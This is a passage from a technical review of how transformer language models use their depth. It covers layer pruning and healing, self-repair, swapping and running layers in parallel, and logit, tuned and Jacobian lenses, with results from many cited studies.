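The results also varied by task. On a lookup task in which Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value stored with a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting a later one had almost no effect. Early layers also mattered most on HellaSwag, where deleting one lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. Losses on multiple-choice maths questions were smaller, up to about 6 points, and extended to layers in the middle of the network. On GSM8K, deleting a single layer of Qwen3-8B, such as layer 6, 23 or 35, could lower accuracy sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

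Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on early layers and reasoning on later ones, but their results for other models don't fully fit this pattern. LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy on the lookup task when they deleted layer 8 or 10. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B depended most on its early and middle layers, as did a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Layers that can be removed from one model without hurting its score on one test may therefore matter for another model or test.

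### Pruning models that reason at length

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and pruning damages this ability quickly. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, compared two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. They tried four ways of choosing layers and afterwards healed each model on its own original training data. The average fall in score, relative to the intact model, was:

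| Reduction in model size | Multiple choice (instruction model) | Short written answers (instruction model) | Long reasoning (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 40% | 25% | 56% | 85% |
| 60% | 41% | 76% | 94% |

A 20% reduction meant removing about six layers. The reasoning model solved six of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, before the reduction and at most one after it. The last column differs from the others in both model and task, so the table does not isolate the effect of either.

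Ding and colleagues also found that healing on web text or generic instructions left scores on harder tasks near zero, while healing on the model's own training data preserved far more of the original performance. Gromov and colleagues healed on web text, which may explain part of the drop they saw on GSM8K.

An alternative is to keep every layer and make each one narrower. At a 40% reduction, the reasoning model lost 78% of its score on average when its layers were narrowed and 85% when layers were deleted. Ding and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than width at that level. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the two narrowing methods did clearly better than deletion, and the other scored below the best deletion method. At a 20% reduction, deleting layers did slightly less harm than narrowing them.

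Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed only a few layers. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME score fell to near zero once about 10% of its 36 layers were removed. They also varied how much the model could write before answering, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still did better when it could write more, but the extra tokens hardly helped after two or three were removed. The pruned models often got stuck in loops. In one answer, s1.1-7B, a second reasoning model, correctly identified the prime number 17 and then kept repeating the same statement about it.

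A long answer requires thousands of forward passes, so slight damage to each can ruin the answer. If every token carries an independent 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake, 37% of 1,000-token answers will avoid one, but only 0.03% of 8,000-token answers will. A collapse on long reasoning can therefore result from fairly small damage to each pass, so it is weak evidence about how many layers a pass needs in sequence.

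Removing individual weights while keeping every layer can also reduce accuracy more on harder problems. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning a reasoning model this way lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on AIME, and raised the average length of its reasoning on GSM8K from 386 to 799 tokens. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines models pruned in the same way that reach the correct answer but then loop without committing to it. A larger drop in accuracy on harder problems therefore does not by itself show that those problems need more depth.

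### When later layers compensate

A model may be using a layer even if deleting it does no harm. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *The Hydra Effect*. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, through a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on a different prompt, then measured the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

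Removing a layer's output has a direct effect and a total effect on the top answer's logit. The direct effect is how much the logit would change if every other part of the model kept its original output. The total effect is how much it changes when later layers respond to their new input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger if later layers had relied on the missing output. A later attention sublayer often contributed more than before, and later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

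This behaviour is known as self-repair. The model was trained without stochastic depth or any similar method, so the behaviour isn't simply a result of training with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. They define self-repair as the total change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head's output lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

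Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, so Norm divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the numbers it divides by before and after, and no later layer responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

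where ΔDE is the change in the direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the removed component contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Deleting a layer leaves nothing in place of its update. When Rushing and Nanda did the same to one head of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on every one of the tokens where that head mattered most.

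A harmless deletion shows that the model can perform about as well without the layer, but the layer may still have contributed to the intact model's output. The remaining layers may fail to compensate when several layers are removed at once, because the deleted block can include both a layer and the one that would have compensated for it. This is one possible reason why MMLU accuracy stays level for so long as layers are removed and then collapses.

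Self-repair even suggests a kind of dependence, since later layers can respond to a change only if they read what earlier ones write. Patrawala and colleagues found something similar in intact models, where the more strongly a layer writes to the residual stream, the more strongly the next layer opposes it. If the first layer of such a pair is removed, the second has less to correct and may write less. The deletion might then do little damage even though the second layer depends closely on the first.

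### When deletion does too much damage

Deletion can also make a layer look more important than it is. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. That vector carries no information about the input, but all later layers were trained with it present and may fail without it. If researchers instead replaced the layer's output with its average over many texts, the model would work as before, showing that only the constant mattered. Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage when an intervention makes later components perform worse.

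Something like this probably happened when Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler way of choosing layers. They deleted the deepest layers except the last, which then received a state from much earlier in the stack. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU soon approached chance. After healing, the results were close to those from choosing layers by angular distance. Since so little training was enough, much of the initial damage must have come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of stored knowledge.

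As the four-digit network illustrated, the damage from deleting a layer does not show that the model computes in a chain of steps, even when the damage reflects work that the layer did.

### What the remaining layers learn from healing

Gromov and colleagues take the similar results of their two methods as strong evidence that healing repairs the join and does not add knowledge. This is plausible for facts, because training on a few hundred million tokens of web text could hardly restore everything that MMLU covers. It is less convincing for computation. The remaining layers might learn to do what the deleted ones did, which would also give the two methods similar results. Even when most of Llama-2-70B's layers are gone, healing brings its loss from the level of guessing back to near the original, and repairing one join seems unlikely to account for that.

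If a pruned model works without healing (further training after the layers are removed), the remaining layers could already do the job. When a model needs healing first, the original may have used the removed layers, even though a shallower model can learn the job. Similarly, Veit and colleagues' image network was trained with 23 blocks at a time, so its results may not show how many blocks a normally trained network uses.

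Even thorough healing has often failed to fully restore reasoning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained all the weights of pruned models on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K's training problems. On the test problems, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (the intact model scored 79.3%), and Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (intact 89.4%). Mistral 7B reached only 11.3% (intact 46.1%).

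Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the models had merely lost the ability to write coherently by asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scoring only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could substantially reduce accuracy. When they removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy across three models fell to 29%, and healing recovered only part of the loss. This is cleaner evidence than GSM8K about what happens inside one forward pass, because the model cannot write down intermediate steps or lose its way in a long answer. One pruned model that did write out its work incorrectly calculated 32 × 6 as 364 and then 364 × 7 as 2,448.

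More training does not necessarily solve the problem. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and training the rest to imitate the original model for about 94 billion tokens, nearly 300 times the most that Gromov and colleagues used. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score, and still did poorly on the one-token arithmetic questions. Nvidia reported better results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so the missing abilities may be recoverable with the right data.

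## Swapping layers and running them side by side

Deleting a layer removes both its contribution to the residual stream and every later layer's response to that contribution. Only the response bears on serial depth. To test it more directly, researchers also keep every layer but change what each one reads, either by swapping two layers or by giving several layers the same input and summing their updates. In another test, they overwrite one layer with a copy of another. Deletion and these other changes each remove something different from the model, although papers often treat them all as tests of redundancy.

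### What each test takes away

Let f and g be the updates of two neighbouring layers, f first, and let h be the state that enters the pair. The intact model produces

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big).$$

If f(h) is small, the last term is approximately $g(h) + J_g f(h)$, where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of g at h. Writing f and g for f(h) and g(h), the output is

$$h + f + g + J_g f.$$

The term $J_g f$ approximates Kim and Lim's δ, which is what the second layer adds because the first one ran before it. The same calculation for each test gives:

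| Change to the pair | Output, to first order | Intact output minus changed output |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the second layer | $h + f$ | $g + J_g f$ |
| Overwrite the second layer with a copy of the first | $h + 2f + J_f f$ | $g - f + (J_g - J_f) f$ |
| Exchange the layers | $h + f + g + J_f g$ | $J_g f - J_f g$ |
| Run them side by side | $h + f + g$ | $J_g f$ |

Running two layers side by side removes only the second layer's response to the first. If the model still works without that response, this is direct evidence of low serial dependence between the layers. If the model still works after the layers are swapped, the evidence is weaker, because swapping changes the output, to first order, by the difference between $J_g f$ and $J_f g$, which can be small even when both terms are large.

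Suppose the state is the number 1, the first layer doubles its input, and the second quadruples its input. The result is 8 in either order. Run side by side, the first layer adds 1 to the state and the second adds 3, giving 5. The result is 3 lower because the second layer no longer acts on what the first layer added. Swapping the layers does not reveal this dependence, just as it did not for the identical layers of the pointer network.

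Swapping two layers can also cause damage when they were independent in their original order, because the swap introduces $J_f g$, a response of the first layer to the second that never occurred in training. Failure after a swap therefore does not prove that the layers formed a chain either.

Running n layers side by side removes one such term for every pair of layers, n(n − 1)/2 in all, as well as smaller terms that involve three or more layers. Running them in pairs, one pair after another, removes only n/2 terms. For ten layers, that is 5 terms instead of 45, and a chain can still pass from one pair to the next. Layers that can run side by side without loss do not necessarily duplicate one another. The network that produced a four-digit code lost nothing when its layers ran side by side, although it needed all of them.

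### Shuffled, repeated and parallel layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried all these changes on the same models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. The title compares the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B with unchanged weights. Swapping two adjacent layers did little harm except near the ends of the stack, much as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Sun and colleagues then altered larger and larger blocks of layers around the middle, and rescaled the scores on five tests so that 0 was chance and 1 was the intact model's performance.

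Filling the block with copies of the centre layer was by far the most damaging change. Scores soon fell to the level of guessing, well below those of a model that skipped the block. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though the states that pass between them look alike. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushed the state away from anything the later layers normally receive.

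Reversing the layers in the block, or putting them in random order, did less harm than skipping the block, so layers evidently still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Random order did less harm than reversal. Reversal flips the order of every pair of layers, while a random order flips half of them on average, which suggests that the original order matters to some extent.

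Parallel running also beat skipping, but it did worse than reversal. That could mean that the layers need to read one another's output, even in the wrong order. There is a simpler possible cause. Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs of the parallel layers instead of adding up their updates. Since each output contains the state that entered the block, averaging M of them gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i u_i(h),$$

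and with ten layers every update shrinks to a tenth of its size. The test removes the interactions and most of the updates together.

Feeding the average back through the same parallel layers, for three rounds in all, improved the scores considerably. This variant and random order were the least harmful of all. Sun and colleagues had predicted the improvement because some layers may act only after others have done their part. But three rounds also restore some of the size lost to averaging, since they add roughly three tenths of each update instead of one tenth. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as one would expect if shrinkage were the main problem.

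The damage depended on the task. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on GSM8K's maths problems and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They fell more slowly on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every test except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that some reasoning within a single forward pass depends on the order of the layers.

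In one example, a question about the cost of three sets of clothes, Llama-2-7B with five middle layers in parallel set up the right multiplications but got them wrong, giving 42 × 3 as 142. This fits what Shrestha and colleagues found with one-token arithmetic questions. The GSM8K scores are weaker evidence, because small errors can build up over a long written answer. ARC avoids this problem because the model only has to choose an option, but it also tests knowledge, so the drop in ARC scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

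Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order, so pre-training alone does not guarantee tolerance to reordering. Training can also encourage this tolerance. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites work by Freiberger and colleagues, who trained image transformers to tolerate a random order of attention layers, with some loss of accuracy.

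### Pairing layers for speed

Running two layers in parallel makes a model faster because two processors can compute them at the same time, though the total amount of arithmetic stays the same. Engineers have therefore tested this on pretrained models, usually summing the layers' updates without scaling them down.

In *CQIL*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) first replaced the input to one layer of LLaMA-1 7B at a time with an earlier layer's input, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they used the immediately preceding layer's input, perplexity hardly changed for most middle layers, though the first and last layers were sensitive. This comes close to testing $J_g f$ alone, for one pair of layers at a time.

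They then ran neighbouring layers side by side in groups of two or four. In LLaMA-1 33B, putting 40 of the 60 layers into groups of four reduced the model to 30 sequential steps and made it respond up to 48% faster. Its average score over ten tests fell from 71.7% to 69.3%.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, used pairs only, in two smaller models. These are some of the results from both papers:

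| Model | Layers run together | Steps left in sequence | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 33B (60 layers) | 24 pairs | 36 | 58.2% → 50.5% | 82.6% → 80.9% |
| LLaMA-1 33B | 10 groups of four | 30 | 58.2% → 52.0% | 82.6% → 80.8% |
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 7 pairs | 25 | 45.8% → 45.3% | 78.2% → 76.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 pairs | 23 | 45.8% → 35.2% | 78.2% → 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 5 pairs | 23 | 56.1% → 54.8% | 75.6% → 73.0% |
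| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 pairs | 20 | 56.1% → 31.1% | 75.6% → 64.1% |

Performance fell most on MMLU. With nine pairs, Llama-2-7B kept about half of its lead over guessing on MMLU, compared with 94% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge. The MMLU score dropped abruptly as the paired region extended further down the stack. It was half a point below the original model's with seven pairs, 5.0 points below with eight and 10.6 below with nine.

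The number of sequential steps left predicts this damage poorly. When Men and colleagues deleted nine layers from Llama-2-7B, which also leaves 23 steps, it lost only 1.4 points on MMLU. Running the nine pairs side by side, by contrast, changed how eighteen layers worked together, starting from layer 10. Similarly, LLaMA-1 33B did slightly better on MMLU with 30 steps than with 36. Zou and colleagues attribute such results to the larger groups starting at later layers, which left more of the early layers untouched.

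The whole approach looks worse when measured by perplexity. Calvo González and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3 by running ten neighbouring layers from a single input, and to 9.1 by running nearly the whole stack, layers 4 to 29, in pairs. They found that groups of three worked less well than pairs. The rise from 6.2 to 9.1 adds 0.38 to the average loss per token, about a fifth of its original value, though they call the damage from pairing minor.

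The similar damage in the two cases makes sense given the number of interactions removed. Running thirteen pairs in parallel removes 13 first-order terms, while running ten layers together removes 45. Calvo González and colleagues conclude that several consecutive layers work at the same level of abstraction, rather than each building on the features of the last. The ten-layer result supports this better than the pairs do, because the paired model still has 19 sequential steps in which layers could build on earlier ones.

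Zou and colleagues go further and describe the lower layers as a pipeline and the upper ones as an ensemble. The independence they found fits an ensemble, but it would fit the four-digit network just as well.

The benchmark scores may understate how much the layers depend on one another, because two designs keep part of $J_g f$. In the fast version of their method, Calvo González and colleagues add both layers' attention outputs to the stream before either MLP runs, so the second layer's MLP can still respond to the first layer's attention. Zou and colleagues also pass attention outputs from one layer in a group to the MLP of the next.

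With seven pairs of layers running side by side, Llama-2-7B has 25 sequential steps, each made up of attention followed by MLPs, and it scored almost as well as before on MMLU without retraining. Questions of that difficulty therefore do not require more than 25 layers in sequence, though the intact model may still use more.

Retraining recovers much of the performance lost by pairing layers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.1% on MMLU when intact and 46.9% with six pairs. Calvo González and colleagues then trained only the paired layers on ordinary text for 8,192 steps of two samples each, which raised the score to 53.0%. Longer training did not improve it further. Zou and colleagues report that, with their own method, half a billion tokens of further training almost restored the original performance. As with healing after deletion, these recoveries do not show how the original model worked.

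Running pairs of layers in parallel gives a modest speed gain. The 2026 journal version of *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* reports a 1.19-fold increase in throughput for Llama-2-7B, with average accuracy 1.5% lower. *EasySpec* (2025) avoids the loss of accuracy by using parallel layers only for drafting. A small model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them, so a mistake in the draft slows generation without changing the final text.

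### Copying a layer or exchanging two

Overwriting a layer and exchanging two layers are easy to confuse, because both put a layer's weights where they do not belong. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured them separately. If P is the intact model's prediction, $P_{i \leftarrow j}$ the prediction with layer j copied over layer i, and $P_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ the prediction with the two exchanged, the distances are

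$$d_{\text{copy}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{i \leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{j \leftarrow i})\big),$$
$$d_{\text{exchange}} = \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{i \leftrightarrow j}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of prompts. The first takes the worse of the two possible copies.

In Qwen3-8B, exchanging layers 25 and 26 gave a distance of 0.056, while copying one over the other gave 0.334. Of 102 pairs of layers no more than three apart, 18 had an exchange distance below 0.10, and none had a copying distance that low. This can happen because, in the first-order expansion, copying replaces one update with another and so changes the output by the full difference g − f, while exchanging keeps both updates and changes only how each layer affects the other's update.

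For neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the exchange distance was on average less than half the copying distance, but for layers three apart the two distances were nearly equal. Exchanging layers three apart also moves them past the two layers in between, which reverses the order of five pairs of layers instead of one. This may be why Sun and colleagues found Pythia sensitive to large-scale reordering, although Garcia found that many neighbouring layers in a smaller Pythia model could be swapped with little effect.

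The gap between the two distances widens during training. Garcia measured it for neighbouring layers at five published checkpoints of two 24-layer Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, the copying distance exceeded the exchange distance by an average of 0.035 before training and 0.263 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B, the average difference grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. The larger model's median difference was only 0.067 at the end, so a few pairs accounted for most of the average. Garcia argues that training gives layers specialised functions that a copy of another layer can't perform, while swapping neighbours still has a fairly small effect.

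The choice of test affects which layers look safe to delete. Garcia used several scores to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, then measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Deleting the layer chosen by exchange distance raised perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 11.2% for copying distance and 9.6% for CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two layers represent the same inputs. Deleting a layer chosen at random raised perplexity by 6.6%, less than deleting the layers chosen by CKA or copying distance. Men and colleagues' Block Influence score, which also measures similarity, picked the same layer as exchange distance.

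With three layers deleted, the exchange score's choice cost 15.3%, or 10.2% when Garcia restricted the choice to a region of similar layers. Copying cost 48.1%, and three random layers cost 17.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two swap tests were about equally good guides to pruning:

| Layers deleted from Llama-3.1-8B | Chosen by exchange | Chosen by copying | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.2% | +9.2% | +20.2% |
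| 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% | +40.4% |
| 5 | +85.0% | +84.7% | +142.1% |

Exchange distances were lower than copying distances for every pair of neighbours in that model too, but both were small for most pairs. A gap between the distances therefore need not change how much damage pruning does. Even in Qwen3-8B, copying distance was a reasonable guide overall. Its rank correlation with the damage from deletion was 0.78 across all pairs of neighbours, compared with 0.62 for exchange distance. Its errors were mainly in choosing the best candidates, which matters most for pruning.

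Deleting the weaker of two layers that can be swapped may still harm the model. Garcia argues that it should do little harm, because layers that can be swapped respond little to each other. But their responses may instead cancel out, and even a layer that doesn't depend on the other may be essential. Garcia's appendix describes this cancellation, which is most likely when the two layers compute similar functions, and presents the link between swapping and safe deletion as an empirical finding without a guarantee.

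The appendix also estimates how strongly a layer can respond to a small change in its input. At layer 20, the largest amplification, averaged over ten prompts, was 0.75 in GPT-2 Medium and 4.5 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-410M it rose to 12.3 at the last layer. Pythia's later layers can therefore respond strongly, but these figures are for the change each layer amplifies most, and the previous layer's update may be quite different. Running the same neighbours side by side would show whether their responses are small or cancel out. Garcia's comparison covers copying, exchanging and deleting layers and averaging their weights, but not running them side by side.

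## When the answer becomes readable, and the proposed stages of inference

Deleting, swapping and pairing layers all change what a model computes. Researchers can also leave the model intact and read what it would predict if it stopped at each layer. Two methods of reading the same state can give very different results, so the layer at which the final answer appears depends on the method. Finding the answer at layer 20 of 32 therefore does not establish that the effective depth for that token is 20.

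### The logit lens

A model's output step normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l).$$

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), introduced it to study GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare it with the model's real output, which one can write in terms of the same state:

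$$W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} u_j(h_j)\Big).$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum, so its prediction is what the model would output without layer $l$ and the layers after it.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the prediction was often close to its final form well before the last layer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". Some answers appeared much later. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

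Gradual convergence like this may have little to do with how many steps a task requires. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. If one layer makes a change using a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of the change using a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. As nostalgebraist pointed out, training should therefore favour spreading a change over many layers, so a prediction that improves over 30 layers might have needed far fewer.

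### Answers in other coordinates

The same post describes how the lens could fail completely. A model could rotate its state vector at every layer before doing anything else. The rotation would lose no information, but multiplying an intermediate state by $W_U$ would produce nonsense.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the output step uses the first as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Rome". Midway through the network the state is (1, 4), and the last layer swaps the two numbers, giving (4, 1). The logit lens shows "Rome" at every layer before the end, even though the state already encoded the answer "Paris" in the coordinate that the output step uses for "Rome".

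Real models have milder versions of this. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. They averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. Between the average final predictions of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter models, it was 0.0068 bits.

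The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. The vector $b_l$ adds the average contribution of the remaining layers, which the logit lens omits. Deleting a layer likewise omits its average contribution, which can make the deletion look too harmful. The matrix $A_l$ accounts for changes of coordinates between layers. In Pythia-12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such high variance that they dominate comparisons between layers, and the rest of the representation drifts steadily with depth.

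The tuned lens often recovers the model's final choice much earlier than the logit lens does. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final choice at a fifth to a third of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. Across the next three fifths, the tuned lens rose to about 56%, while the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%. Someone using only the logit lens would conclude that the prediction barely changes until the last fifth of the network.

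### Readable answers that the model may not use

A learned lens can err in the other direction, making an answer readable before the model has computed it. Suppose two coordinates each hold one piece of evidence for "Paris", and a later layer adds them. The lens can learn to add them at an earlier layer. A lens can also predict the final answer from a feature that is only correlated with it. If "of" precedes "the" often enough, the lens can predict "the" from a state that records only "of", even if the model computes "the" another way.

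Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same information as the lens. They searched the residual stream for the directions that most influenced the lens, then erased each one in the model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions that influenced the lens more also tended to influence the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the most important part of a state with the corresponding part from another text and compared how the two predictions changed. The changes agreed better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, but agreement was weaker at early layers, where it matters most for claims about early answers.

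A correct answer that is readable at an intermediate layer may not be the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels. In three models, BLOOM-560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, an intermediate layer gave better answers than the last one, and accuracy then fell to chance. Exiting at the intermediate layer would have made these models more accurate, but it would have changed their answers rather than producing the same ones sooner.

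The layer at which an answer arrives also depends on whether arrival means first becoming the top token or remaining the top token through the last layer. If the top tokens at six successive layers are "the", "Paris", "the", "Lyon", "Paris" and "Paris", the final answer first appears at the second layer and settles at the fifth. Belrose and colleagues call the layer where the answer settles the prediction depth, and use it to measure how difficult a prompt is.

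The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, defines readability differently. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formula as

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big),$$

where the average runs over prompts, positions $t$ and the same or later positions $t'$. Softmax is the step that converts logits into probabilities. The matrix $J_l$ measures how a small change at layer $l$ alters final states, so the lens translates a state according to its typical effect on what the model will write, now or later. It does not learn to match the final prediction. But it relies on averaged derivatives, which can miss effects such as an attention head that already attends to one position with near certainty.

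*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the paper's core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, including the claim that some intermediate variables sit in a space these lenses can read. For example, if a model works out a city before naming its country, the city may be readable in the middle of the network even though it never becomes the next token. Tracking only the final answer would miss that step.

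### Early guesses of common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used tuned lenses to follow predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur. The ten most frequent tokens, including words like "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

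At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these early guesses. They also replaced almost all first-layer guesses outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Across the models, 60–80% of early guesses changed. This is consistent with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that between a fifth and a third of first-layer readings match the final token.

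Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. On their account, early layers lack context, so their guesses rely on the statistics of the language, and later layers correct those guesses as context becomes available. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers' predictions, probably because it decodes those layers badly.

It is harder to establish whether the model itself makes these guesses, because the tuned lens could produce "the" as its top guess everywhere even if an early state contained no useful information. Given such a state, the lens could do no better than assign every token its average probability at every position. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and no other token is as common, "the" would get a probability of 5% each time and be the top guess at 100% of positions.

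One of Gupta and colleagues' checks does not address this. They found that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but so does the uninformative lens just described. An artefact of the lens would also not appear at every layer, contrary to their argument, because the lens falls back on its default only where it can extract little information from the state.

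In their other, stronger check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common early prediction. Early states therefore do seem to favour at least this one token. But later layers may compute the answer from other information in the stream, in which case they would not be refining the early guess.

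### Refinement or new computation

The top token can change even when the probability distribution barely does. If "the" has a probability of 0.30 and "a" has 0.28, swapping the two changes the top prediction, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. If "the" instead rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and every other probability shrinks in proportion, the top prediction stays the same but the divergence is about 1.03. The share of predictions that later layers overturn is therefore a poor measure of how much those layers change the distribution.

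A more useful question is where the information that decides the answer came from. In the "plasma" example, the model needed to retrieve a particular word from earlier in the text. The last layers may have used attention to fetch that word, adding information that the previous state at that position lacked, or they may have only changed the coordinates of a word already present there. Both cases look the same through the logit lens. A tuned lens can help distinguish them, but its failure to read a word does not prove that the word is absent, since it can apply only a linear map and a shift.

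Layers may also counteract each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found for adjacent layers in most of the model families they tested. A token could therefore rise and fall in a lens's ranking without any new information reaching the position.

Serial depth depends on whether each step needs the result of an earlier one, so even a clean division between refinement and new computation would not determine it. The square-root network refined one estimate five times, and each step needed the previous result. In the four-digit network, every layer computed something new without needing another layer's result. The revisions Gupta and colleagues found show that the layers after the first matter to the prediction, but a single layer reading the whole context could make most of those revisions, or twenty layers could make them in sequence.

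### Stopping early

In early exit, a model outputs an intermediate prediction that is good enough and skips the remaining layers. Stopping a 32-layer model after layer 20 skips 12 layers, or 37.5% of the layer computation for that token. How early a model can safely stop varies by token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Part of that gap may arise because the lens often ranks a common word first when the hidden state still contains little information about the next token.

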